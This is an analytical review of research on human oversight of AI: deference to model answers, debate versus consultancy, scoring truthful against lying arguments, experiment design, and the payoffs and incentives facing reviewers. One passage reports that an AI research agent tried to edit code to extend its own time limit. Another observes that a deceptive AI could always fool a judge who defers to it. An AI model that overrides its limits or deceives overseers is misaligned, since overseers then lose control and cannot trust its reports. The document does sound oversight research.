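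People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would again have scored 75%. A separate group of ten people who had only a search engine and never saw the AI's answer scored 73%.

That last figure is surprising because the ten presumably made different mistakes from GPT-4, so people with both the AI's answer and twenty minutes online should have been able to beat either alone. Two of the ten also scored higher than all 106 assisted participants, at 90% and 88%. The group is too small, and was not randomly assigned, so these results don't establish that the AI lowered anyone's score. But scores varied much less among assisted participants, as one would expect if most of them gave the AI's answer.

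The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. More evidence should, on average, lower an ideal observer's confidence in wrong answers, at least when confidence is measured in log-odds, as it was here. It can still sometimes raise that confidence, for instance when the observer finds a misleading web page.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A conference version of their work, *Confirmation Bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), includes participants' explanations. Several had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as support. One who couldn't follow the legal sources wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

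It is sensible to fall back on a source that is usually right, but a mistake to become more confident in its answer because a search found nothing, when the search would probably have found nothing whether or not the answer was right. The experiment had no group that reconsidered the AI's answer without doing research, so some of the rise could be delayed trust in the AI rather than an effect of the research. The pattern is also based on only 12 questions, the ones GPT-4 got wrong.

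The lists of research questions didn't help, perhaps because they weren't very good. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for those 12 questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly worse than those without them. The difference disappeared among the other 39, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

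Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simple kinds of help they tested. They mention a longer debate between AI systems as a stronger method they didn't try.

### How often the AI is wrong decides what deference earns

In a *debate*, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may be able to question it. In the standard version, the experimenter assigns the consultant's answer at random, so that answer is wrong half the time. In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers. Both experiments by Recchia and colleagues used forms of open consultancy, with or without extra help.

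These choices determine how hard deference is to beat. A judge who always believes a randomly assigned consultant is right 50% of the time. A judge who always believes an open consultant is right as often as the AI is. The participants in the first of Recchia and colleagues' experiments accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and corrected 37.5% of its wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same whatever the model's accuracy, the results would be:

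| How often the AI is right | Accuracy of deference | Accuracy of the same participants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% |

The same people, with the same skill, would beat deference by ten points in one experiment and lose to it by twelve in another. The two are equal when the AI is right about 68% of the time. (In practice, people who knew that the AI was nearly always right would overrule it less often, so the last row is probably too harsh.)

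A finding that debate beats consultancy is weaker than it sounds. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), following work by Kenton and colleagues, objects that such a finding shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one side, which is wrong half the time.

They find accuracy under open consultancy equally unsatisfactory. If the AI picked an answer and the judge always believed it, the judge would often be very accurate with today's models. In a quick test on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time. But this procedure involves no oversight, and an AI trying to deceive the judge would succeed every time.

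### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much better an AI does by telling the truth than by lying. The researcher runs the same question twice. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability p⊤. In the other it argues for the false answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability p⊥. The *agent score difference* is:

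ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥

If the judge gives 80% to the truthful AI's answer and 60% to the lying AI's, the difference in log probability (natural log) is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives 100% to both, so the difference is zero. Unlike accuracy, this measure doesn't depend on how often the AI lies.

The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Its measure was a version based on the Brier score, equal to twice the difference between p⊤ and p⊥, so it ranges from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format. The judge scored 1.24 working alone and about the same (1.23) after reading a one-sided argument. Consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions, scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so letting this judge talk to the AI seems to have made it easier to fool.

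No people took part, so these results are at most weak evidence about human overseers. The models also argued for false answers because they were told to, which may be a poor imitation of an AI that lies for its own reasons.

The agent score difference answers a different question from the comparison with deference. It is useful for training, where a model should earn more by being truthful. It can't show whether a particular overseer is worth employing, because that depends on how often the AI is wrong and how bad each mistake is. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants accepted 82% of the model's right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the score is about 0.39, against zero for deference, although deference was more accurate. (The comparison is rough, because the right and wrong answers were to different questions.)

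### Debates with human judges

Two recent experiments found that debate helps people more than consultancy does. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. The final gap of ten points is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

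The newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 people across its human experiments judge statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and each person saw only one exchange.

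In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The contrast is less striking because the debate group started ten points lower, below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages also imply that the debate group had only 92 people, so its final score isn't clearly above 50%.

Two other groups, whose members judged a debate before discussing it with other people or with AI models, provide better evidence. Adding them to the main group gives about 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, clearly better than guessing. Discussion added almost nothing, but Carro and colleagues got 65.3% by combining the judges' separate answers in a vote weighted by confidence. In the main group and the group that discussed with people, combined, judges who were at least 75% confident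 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone.

None of these results beats deference. A debate offers no single answer to defer to, because the two sides always disagree, so the natural comparison is with asking a model directly. Carro and colleagues put the same questions to five commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chosen as judges because they were weaker than the debater. Before seeing any debate, these models were right 85% to 93% of the time. Someone who accepted the answers of any one of them would have done far better than the people who read the debates, even with voting.

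A supporter of debate could fairly reply that the method is meant for cases where nobody can trust a model's direct answer, and that these models had no reason to lie. But that leaves debate's advantage over deference untested. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. Carro and colleagues' experiment did not make this comparison, because the researchers assigned the answers that its consultant argued for.

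## Did the experiments give participants a problem they could solve?

Researchers often attribute the mistakes of assisted people to bias. Recchia and colleagues attributed growing confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, and Jain and colleagues reported overreliance among people who saw an AI's verdicts. Both claims imply that people used their information badly, but wrong answers alone are not enough evidence of that.

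Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, set a condition for such claims. Researchers can blame bias only if a rational agent who had the same instructions, and perceived everything perfectly, could have worked out the best response. (The paper is the final version of the one in which Hullman and colleagues set out the parts of a decision.)

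A rational person always has a best choice, but it depends on what they believe and want. If an experiment doesn't tell participants how often changes are flawed or how bad each mistake is, they have to guess, and they will guess differently. The researcher then judges them all by the solution to a problem that only the researcher knows.

Suppose participants in a code-review study see only the AI's flags. They know that approving a flawed change loses 10, that blocking a sound one loses 1, and that the AI is right 88% of the time. A sensible participant might infer that an unflagged change has a 12% chance of being flawed. That is above the 9.1% threshold for blocking, so they would block every change and lose 0.8 per change on average, instead of the 0.48 they would lose by following the AI. The true chance of a flaw in an unflagged change is 5.3%, but participants could not have worked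 that out from the 88%. An analyst might mistakenly conclude that they blocked everything because they distrust AI.

### What participants need to know

Hullman and colleagues recommend that experimenters communicate:

- the possible states, such as flawed and sound
- the available actions
- the scoring rule, meaning how good each action is in each state
- enough about how signals relate to states to calculate the chance of each state

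The scoring rule matters even if nobody's pay depends on it, because without it there is no best action to find.

Experimenters can provide the last item in several ways. They can state the base rate and the AI's error rates, or show participants past cases with the AI's verdicts and the true answers. If the signal gives the probability of each state, as a good forecast does, participants don't need a prior. Experimenters can also reveal the right answer after every decision, but this takes many trials because people learn very little from one case.

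### A review of 46 studies

To see how often researchers meet this standard, Hullman and colleagues drew a random sample of 46 studies from Lai and colleagues' survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Most of the studies date from 2018 to 2021. Two members of Hullman's team each coded part of the sample and discussed the difficult studies.

The review left out seven studies on matters such as perceived fairness or taste in music, which have no right answer to score against. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

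| Did participants have a well-defined problem? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Only in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| Too little detail to tell | 4 |

Ten of the 39 studies (26%) met the standard at least in part. Hullman and colleagues also write that "at best, over 70%" failed, but by their own counts 64% definitely failed, and the figure reaches 74% only if all the unclear studies failed too.

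Only seven of the 39 studies consistently judged participants by the rule that determined their pay. According to the study-by-study results, four of those seven also gave participants a well-defined problem in every condition.

The coding was lenient toward studies that paid everyone the same amount regardless of their answers. Hullman and colleagues counted these fourteen studies as having a clear scoring rule because every answer gets the same score, even though such a rule makes every answer equally good.

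The exact count is uncertain because only one person classified most of the studies, and the paper gives no figure for how often the two coders would have agreed. In a blog post about an earlier draft, Jessica Hullman reported 6 of 35 studies rather than 10 of 39, so some classifications evidently changed. The general finding is safer, since nearly two thirds of the studies would have failed even if all four unclear ones had passed. The sample is too old to show whether newer studies do better.

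Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in their work on reliance. Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which used law school admission questions, gave participants a problem they could solve. Lai and Tan's, on deceptive hotel reviews, did so only in some conditions, perhaps because some groups learned the AI's accuracy and others didn't.

### Booking a flight

Hullman and colleagues use an imaginary experiment to show how a careful-looking study can fail. An AI predicts whether flights will be delayed, and 500 participants each see 20 flights and decide whether to book each one. They start with $10 and lose $0.50 whenever they book a delayed flight or decline one that is on time. For each flight they see its details, the AI's prediction and "the model's confidence in its prediction", which ranges from 50% to 100%. They know that the AI predicts 80% of the flights correctly, but not how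 many flights are delayed.

Some participants, chosen at random, also see an explanation of each prediction. They follow wrong advice more often than the rest, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance.

The states, actions and payoffs are clear here. Since both mistakes are equally bad, participants should book any flight with less than a 50% chance of delay. But nothing they see gives them the probability of delay. The confidence figure is the probability that the AI is right given the flight's details, but it doesn't take into account what the AI predicted.

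To see why this matters, suppose that 100 flights all have a confidence figure of 70%:

| AI's prediction | Flights | AI is right about |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| Delayed | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Total | 100 | 70 (70%) |

The 70% figure is accurate for the whole group. But when the AI predicts a delay, the chance of one is only 40%, so booking is the best choice. Participants who rely on the 70% will pass up all 40 of these flights, and 24 of them will leave on time. The researchers would count those 24 as overreliance, although the participants had no way to know better. The AI's overall accuracy of 80% doesn't help, because it also combines the two kinds of prediction.

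(If the figure took account of every detail the AI used, and the AI always made the same prediction from the same details, the two probabilities would be identical. They come apart when a figure is accurate only on average over a varied group of flights. Even where they are identical, participants can't tell this from the phrase "confidence in its prediction".)

The simplest fix is to show participants a clearly labeled probability that the AI is right, given both the flight's details and the AI's prediction. In the example, they would see 90% beside a prediction of "on time" and 40% beside a prediction of "delayed". They would no longer need to know how common delays are, and Hullman and colleagues warn that telling them might only confuse them. Alternatively, the researchers could keep the old figure and show participants enough past flights to learn what it means.

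Experiments also have to state the payoffs explicitly. In another version of the example, booking earns 0.5 points if the flight is on time and loses 1 if it is delayed, while not booking loses 0.5 if the flight is on time and earns 0.8 if it is delayed. Booking is then best only if the chance of delay is below about 36%. A flight with a 40% chance of delay is worth booking under the original rule but not under this one.

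Even without repairs, the original study would show that explanations changed what people did, because the researchers assigned the explanations at random. But it couldn't show that either group relied on the AI too much.

### Where the losses come from

Once participants have a problem they can solve, researchers can ask where they went wrong. Hullman and colleagues list four sources of loss, which follow the steps of a decision:

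- *Prior loss*: the person starts with different beliefs from the ones in the benchmark.
- *Receiver loss*: the person fails to extract the information in the signal, for example by misreading a chart.
- *Updating loss*: the person takes in the information but doesn't revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The radiologists who treated an AI's prediction as independent of their own reading are an example.
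- *Optimization loss*: the person has the right beliefs but doesn't choose the best action. This includes lapses from tiredness and slips in using the response scale.

A person may also misunderstand the task, which can contribute to any of these.

The sources can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an overseer in the code-review example has only the AI's flags, and the experimenter has explained the base rate, the AI's error rates and the losses. The best policy is to follow the flags, but the overseer blocks everything. There are at least five possible explanations:

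| Source of the loss | What goes wrong | Chance they would give that an unflagged change is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | They think half of all changes are flawed | 18% |
| Receiver | They can't tell which changes the AI has flagged | 20% |
| Updating | They reason that the AI misses 20% of flawed changes, so 20% of unflagged changes must be flawed | 20% |
| Optimization | They don't realize that approval is best at this probability | 5.3% |
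| Misunderstanding | They think that blocking sound work loses nothing | 5.3% |

The verdicts are the same in every row. Asking for a probability would separate the first three explanations from the last two. Telling all five apart would take more questions, such as how many changes are flawed overall, whether the AI flagged this one, and what the loss is for blocking a sound change. The answers matter because the remedies differ. For example, a more visible flag would not help someone who has the base rate wrong.

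Hullman and colleagues leave open how best to estimate each loss. They also point out that testing for any particular bias means testing whether participants understood the task. If nobody had told this overseer that 20% of changes are flawed, it would be unfair to blame them for believing that 50% are.

### Auditing two oversight experiments

The studies by Recchia et al. and Jain et al. are more recent than those in the review, and both tested people checking an AI's output. The table summarizes what participants knew.

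| | Recchia and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Two, exactly one of them correct | Accurate, or one of several ways of falling short |
| How often the AI was right | "Most of the time" | Warnings that it could be wrong, and a confidence figure in some groups |
| Scoring | Confident wrong answers are "much worse" | Try to give the correct rating |
| Pay | Mostly flat | Hourly, with an accuracy bonus in a separate test |

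Both studies would probably fail the test, but some of their conclusions don't depend on passing it.

In both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, the AI was right on 75% of the questions, but participants knew only that it was right "most of the time". This was enough to solve part of the problem, because with two possible answers, someone with no evidence of their own should accept the AI's answer whether "most" means 55% or 95%.

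Participants didn't have enough information to tell when to overrule the AI, because that depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a participant has independent evidence that favours the other answer by two to one. If the AI is right 75% of the time, its answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the chance is 43%, and the participant should overrule it.

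Participants also had little guidance on what to maximize. The only bonus in the first experiment was £6 for people whose questioning strategies made an AI more accurate on other questions. In the second, the first wave of participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and their instructions described their research process and their record of it as most important.

The comparison with deference is still valid, because participants in the first experiment were less accurate than the AI, whatever they had been told. (Participants who always accepted the AI's answers in conversation might have scored slightly more or less than 75%, because those answers didn't always match the ones it had given beforehand.) This doesn't show that participants overruled the AI irrationally, since someone who took "most of the time" to mean 60% had good reason to overrule it more often than someone who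 knew the real figure. The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are also still valid, including the one that showed lists of research questions didn't help.

The diagnosis of confirmation bias is less secure. A rational agent might have grown more confident after the research in the second experiment, depending on what participants had reason to believe about their searches. For example, nobody told them how often twenty minutes online would expose a mistake about Lojban grammar. The instructions may have contributed to the increase, since people in the first wave who finished early had to spend their remaining time checking claims in the AI's answer. But confidence also rose in the second wave, which had no such rule and paid for accuracy, so neither the rule nor the first wave's flat pay can fully explain it.

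Researchers can test for error without knowing what participants believed about the AI. A rational person can't expect research to raise their probability that the AI is right, because if they did, they should raise it before starting. Over many questions, rises and falls should roughly cancel out. If research kept raising someone's probabilities across 48 questions, that person must have been starting too low or finishing too high, and had plenty of chances to notice. Recchia and colleagues recorded the probabilities that this test would need.

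It would have been easy to tell participants that the AI was right about 75% of the time. (The first experiment would have needed a further change. The AI had got exactly one of each person's four questions wrong, so anyone who knew this and caught the mistake early could have trusted it completely afterwards.)

Jain and colleagues told raters more about the assistant's weaknesses than about its reliability. They described it in the tutorial as still learning and liable to make mistakes, and warned on the screen that its evidence could be misleading. The published description of the instructions doesn't mention how often the assistant's verdicts were right or what share of the sentences were accurate. A rational rater who saw a verdict without a confidence figure would have had little basis for deciding how much weight to give it.

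Raters who saw confidence figures had a better-defined problem. The researchers told them to think of the percentage as the likelihood that the AI had rated the sentence correctly. This is close to what the flight study lacked, because the percentage refers to the verdict on the screen. However, Jain and colleagues report how well the figures matched the AI's accuracy only for both verdicts together. A figure of 65% might therefore have been too high when the AI called a sentence accurate and too low when it called one inaccurate, or the reverse.

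An ideal rater would do at least as well with the AI's confidence figure as without it, so equal results in the two groups would not mean that they had used their information equally well. In practice, the figure seems to have made little difference. Among raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts, those who also saw its confidence were right on 84% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 86% for those who didn't.

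The scoring was also unclear. Raters could say that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, though the researchers asked them to avoid this. The analysis counted that answer as a mistake, so guessing could never score worse.

Despite these problems, the measured effects of each display on accuracy still hold, including the finding that verdicts with reasoning made raters worse on sentences the AI got wrong. But that drop doesn't establish overreliance, because anyone who gives sensible weight to a verdict that is right 60% of the time will tend to do worse on the other 40%. Wrong verdicts also misled raters in the separate bonus test, who had a clearer reason to be accurate, so vague incentives probably don't explain the effect. But those raters still had no figure for the AI's accuracy. A company could reasonably use these results to decide what to show its raters, but they are weaker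 grounds for training raters to be more sceptical.

### Are vague instructions more realistic?

Real overseers rarely know the base rate or have a table of payoffs, so one could object that supplying them makes an experiment less realistic.

Jessica Hullman replies in the blog post that people don't bring their everyday goals and beliefs into an experiment. A code reviewer who will have to repair a broken release has a reason for caution that a paid participant lacks. If participants each guess differently at the missing goals and beliefs, we have no reason to expect their combined guesses to resemble how real reviewers think. The paper adds that relying on participants' background knowledge is unfair to them, because researchers are then partly scoring how well that knowledge matches the data they happened to choose.

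The objection is still partly valid because an experienced reviewer has learned roughly what share of changes are flawed, and an experiment that gives participants this share doesn't test that knowledge. Guo and colleagues account for some of it by treating people's first judgments as a signal.

Changing a task so that it has a best choice can also make it a poor test of the information participants are shown. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study of election forecasts in which participants earn money if their candidate wins a simulated election. They can vote for free, but their votes don't affect the simulation, so voting and not voting are equally good and no forecast display can lead to better decisions. Charging $0.25 per vote would make not voting the best choice. But then anyone who understood the simulation would never vote, and the study would measure confusion about the rules.

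Hullman and colleagues' criterion applies to claims about bias, and researchers can describe performance without meeting it. If they assign AI help at random and accuracy rises, they can conclude that the AI helped, even if participants didn't know the priors or payoffs. They can't conclude that the unaided participants were deciding badly. A description of performance may be enough for an organisation choosing between two assistants, provided the participants and their incentives resemble its own staff and their incentives.

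The distinction between poor reasoning and missing information matters more when the organisation wants to improve its overseers, since training people to reason better won't help much if they only lack information. Researchers could test which is the main problem by telling a random half of participants the AI's error rates and the payoffs. If that half did much better, most of the shortfall would have come from missing information, which is easy to supply.

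## What decision does a working overseer face?

Experimenters can tell participants the error rates and payoffs because they set the problem. In a workplace, somebody has to find out the error rates and decide the payoffs, and often nobody has. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Others concentrated on borderline grades or on the kinds of mistake the AI seemed prone to. Afterwards, participants asked for a clearer account of their task and responsibilities.

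The best of these approaches depends on how often the AI is wrong, whether an undeserved point matters as much as a missing one, and what else the experts could do with the 20 minutes.

### More than approve or block

Participants in experiments usually accept or reject an answer. Gaube and colleagues list other actions an overseer might take, which are to correct an output, halt a process, flag a case, escalate it to someone else, or have the system retrained.

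Adding one action can change which decisions are best. In the code-review example, 20% of changes are flawed, approving a flawed change loses 10 and blocking a sound one loses 1. Suppose the overseer can also investigate a change, which always reveals whether it is flawed but takes time equivalent to a loss of 0.4. Investigating is better than approving when the chance of a flaw is above 4%, and better than blocking when it is below 60%. The overseer should then block the changes that both they and the AI object to, approve those that neither objects to, and investigate the 296 in every 1,000 on which they disagree. This reduces the lowest achievable loss per change from 0.384 to 0.294. In an experiment that offered only approval and blocking, the same overseer would have to block all 296 to minimize loss, including 208 sound ones, and might look far too cautious.

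Escalation is harder to value because its benefit depends on what the next person does. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they noticed a risk that neither of the two designated overseers would take full responsibility. If each relies on the other to check properly, a second overseer may add very little.

Other actions concern the system rather than a single case. A radiologist who corrects an AI's report can also tell the hospital that the AI keeps making the same mistake, and the hospital may stop using it for some patients. The first few such warnings can prevent far more harm than the individual corrections, but a score that adds up the radiologist's payoffs case by case would omit this benefit.

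With AI agents, the actions available to an overseer also depend on timing. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to distinguish steering an agent in advance, monitoring it while it works and auditing it afterwards. They give the example of Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which tried to edit the code to extend a time limit when its experiments exceeded it. An overseer who looked only at the finished results might not have noticed a problem, but denying the system access to that part of the code would have prevented the edit. However, the overseer has to set permissions before there is any evidence about what the agent will do, and so must choose a rule for many possible cases instead of judging one.

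### The same judgment at different stakes

Teams often leave the payoffs unstated, but an evaluator can infer them from the team's decisions. A team that approves changes with a 5% chance of a flaw and blocks those with a 15% chance is acting as if a missed flaw were between 6 and 19 times as bad as a needless block. This inference depends on the team's probabilities and decisions being sound, which is what the evaluator set out to test. Asking the people who bear the consequences how they weigh the two errors is safer, and a rough range may be enough to choose between two assistants.

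The payoffs also depend on what the judgment is for. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that a coding agent's change is flawed.

If the agent is waiting for permission to apply the change, the overseer is deciding whether to intervene in real time. The overseer has to weigh the harm from a flaw, and how easily someone could undo it, against the delay, because a decent answer now may be worth more than a correct one tomorrow.

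If the code change is part of a test to decide whether to release the agent, the overseer's judgment is evidence about thousands of future changes. A flaw in the change does no harm itself, since nobody will run the code, but missing it could contribute to a bad release. The payoff therefore depends on the release decision and can't be assigned to each judgment separately.

If a judgment is used as a training signal, its value depends on the other judgments. Suppose an overseer grades 1,000 changes and gets 50 wrong. If the mistakes are scattered at random, training may largely average them out, but if all 50 are approvals of the same hidden flaw, the model learns to produce that flaw. Accuracy is 95% in both cases. A payoff that only adds up individual cases doesn't distinguish them either, even if it weights missed flaws heavily.

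### When flaws are rare

Flaws may also be much rarer at work than in an experiment. In the studies by Recchia et al. and Grunde-McLaughlin et al., a quarter to a half of the AI's answers were wrong. Such high error rates give researchers enough mistakes to study, but they can change which policy is best.

Suppose that only 1% of code changes are flawed, and everything else in the example stays the same. An AI flag raises the chance of a flaw to 7.5%, and a worrying reading raises it to 2.9%. Neither reaches the 9.1% threshold for blocking, so an overseer with only one signal does best to approve everything, for an expected loss of 0.1 per change. When both signals point to a flaw, the chance is 19.5%, and blocking is best. Out of 10,000 changes, blocking in these cases stops 48 flawed changes and 198 sound ones, which reduces the expected loss to 0.072 per change.

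An evaluator who tested either signal alone would conclude that it was worthless. Judging policies by accuracy would also be misleading, because approving everything is right 99% of the time, while the best policy is right only 97.5% of the time.

The best policy is now the confirmer's, which is to block a change only if both the overseer and the AI object. This was the worst of the policies we compared when 20% of changes were flawed. The follower, who blocks whatever the AI flags, now loses 0.119 and would do better to approve everything. Blocking a change when either the overseer or the AI objects was previously the best policy, but it now loses 0.285.

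| Share of changes that are flawed | Best policy when a missed flaw is ten times as bad as a needless block |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4% | Approve everything |
| 0.4% to 2.4% | Block if both object |
| 2.4% to 13% | Follow the AI |
| 13% to 47% | Block if either objects |
| Above 47% | Block everything |

A company that trained its reviewers on a test set with many flaws could therefore teach them a policy that does harm at work.

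### The cost of attention

These figures leave out the time it takes to read a change. Suppose reading one adds a loss of 0.05, a twentieth of the loss from a needless block. If 1% of changes are flawed, reading all 10,000 adds a loss of 500 but prevents a loss of only 282. Reading is useful only for the 1,070 changes that the AI flags, because nothing a reviewer found in the others would justify blocking them. Reading just the flagged changes adds 53.5 and prevents the same loss. A reviewer who skips the other 8,930 uses their time well, provided the assumed error rates for the AI still hold.

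This makes it hard to tell whether an overseer who approves nearly everything is careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. The company thinks review can become habitual, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. But most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If reading a command takes ten seconds and one command in 10,000 is harmful, reading them all is worthwhile only if the harm from that command is worse than losing about 28 hours of work. Deleting a customer database would be worse than that, but breaking a test wouldn't.

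Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have shifted their attention, which could be a better use of their time, but the study doesn't establish that they interrupted at the right moments.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Across five studies, 731 participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time.

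Participants accepted more of the wrong suggestions when the mazes were bigger. In the hardest mazes, highlighting the AI's path reduced these mistakes, because people could see where the path went through a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference in easier mazes, and a written list of moves ("left, up, right") helped less than highlighting. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

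Higher pay also led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in a study of 114 participants, where a correct answer earned either one cent or 50 cents. Since the AI was right about 80% of the time, checking could raise the chance of a correct answer by at most 20 percentage points. Checking was therefore worth up to 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Declining to trace a path through a 50-by-50 maze for a fifth of a cent isn't clear evidence of bias.

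*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that in much AI oversight, people could understand most individual actions if they spent long enough on them, but AI systems take far too many actions for that. It therefore recommends judging oversight methods by the quality they achieve for a given amount of human time. It also suggests that the best amount of time per judgment could rise. If more capable models learn more from each training label, a company might do better to collect fewer labels and spend more time on each.

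In the code-review example where 1% of changes are flawed, reading only flagged changes prevents over nine times as much loss per hour as reading everything. It is better for an overseer to keep checking as long as the next hour is expected to prevent more loss than it costs than to maximize the loss prevented per hour, because an overseer could reach that maximum by checking one very suspicious change and then stopping.

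Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, derive a rule for spending a limited budget of human judgments. In their setup, an AI scores every aspect of a case, and a person scores only a few. The aim is to predict a final outcome with the lowest squared error. In the simplest version, with a linear model and one numerical score per aspect, the value of asking a person about aspect j is:

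Value = βⱼ² × Var(Hⱼ⊥)

Here Hⱼ⊥ is the part of the person's score that the AI's scores don't predict, and βⱼ is how strongly that part affects the outcome. Human input is worth asking for when it is unpredictable and relevant. Suppose people's views on a paper's clarity have an unpredicted variance of 4 and a weight βⱼ of 0.1, while their views on its evidence have an unpredicted variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The AI predicts the clarity scores less well, but asking about the evidence is worth 0.25 and asking about clarity only 0.04.

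Tan and colleagues tried this on about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with ten aspects per paper. A model using only the AI's scores missed the average reviewer's rating by about 0.7 points. With one well-chosen human score, the error fell below 0.55. Two or three human scores were usually enough to match a model that had all ten, though with the weakest AI it took four or five. Asking about the aspects where AI and human scores seemed most likely to disagree did worse, as one would expect from the formula.

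The saving in human time is less certain. An AI extracted the human scores from complete reviews, so no reviewer assessed only part of a paper. A reviewer asked to judge only the evidence may still have to read most of the paper. The outcome was the reviewers' own average rating, so the experiment tested how well a few of their opinions predict their overall opinion. The formula also assumes squared error, so it can favour collecting information that would never change a decision to approve or block.

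### Paying people to stay alert

An overseer's payoff can differ from the organisation's, because the organisation suffers the loss from a missed flaw but the overseer has to make the effort to find it. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can make this worse by rewarding people for accepting AI output quickly.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon studied what happens when an organisation pays overseers to stay vigilant. They found that vigilance becomes more expensive to motivate as AI becomes more reliable, a result summarized in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

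In their model, an AI is wrong with probability p. The overseer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which costs them c(e), and corrects an AI error with probability q(e). The final answer is then right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the organisation pays R for each right answer, the overseer increases their effort until the extra pay no longer exceeds the extra cost:

R · p · q′(e) = c′(e)

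If p is small, R must be large to produce the same effort. Yin and colleagues suggest the simple case q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, where the overseer chooses e = Rp. The table shows the R needed for an effort of 0.5, at which c(e) is 0.125 per answer.

| AI's error rate | Pay for a right answer | Average pay per answer | Errors corrected per 1,000 answers | Pay per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
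| 20% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 100 | 22.5 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.5 | 999,500 |

Almost all the money pays overseers for answers the AI got right by itself. Yin and colleagues also prove that under any scheme where pay depends only on which answers are right, and never falls when more of them are, the amount needed to sustain effort still grows without limit as p approaches zero, though perhaps much more slowly.

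The result assumes that pay can't be negative. With an error rate of 1%, a fine of 50 for each missed error would produce the same effort and cost the overseer only 0.25 per answer on average, which a modest salary could cover. But few people would take a job with rare, enormous fines, some of which would fall on people who had checked carefully and still missed an error. Blame can act as a fine, but a penalty motivates checking only if checking makes a difference. Passi and Singh warn that overseers may be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

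The model also leaves out conscientiousness. Wharton's summary asserts that professional norms aren't enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The mathematics can't settle this empirical claim, but there is some evidence for it. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, described in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse AI stayed more alert. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people also made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions.

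An organisation might therefore reasonably prefer a less reliable AI. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about organisations that need their staff to make an effort. Wharton's summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks need their attention.

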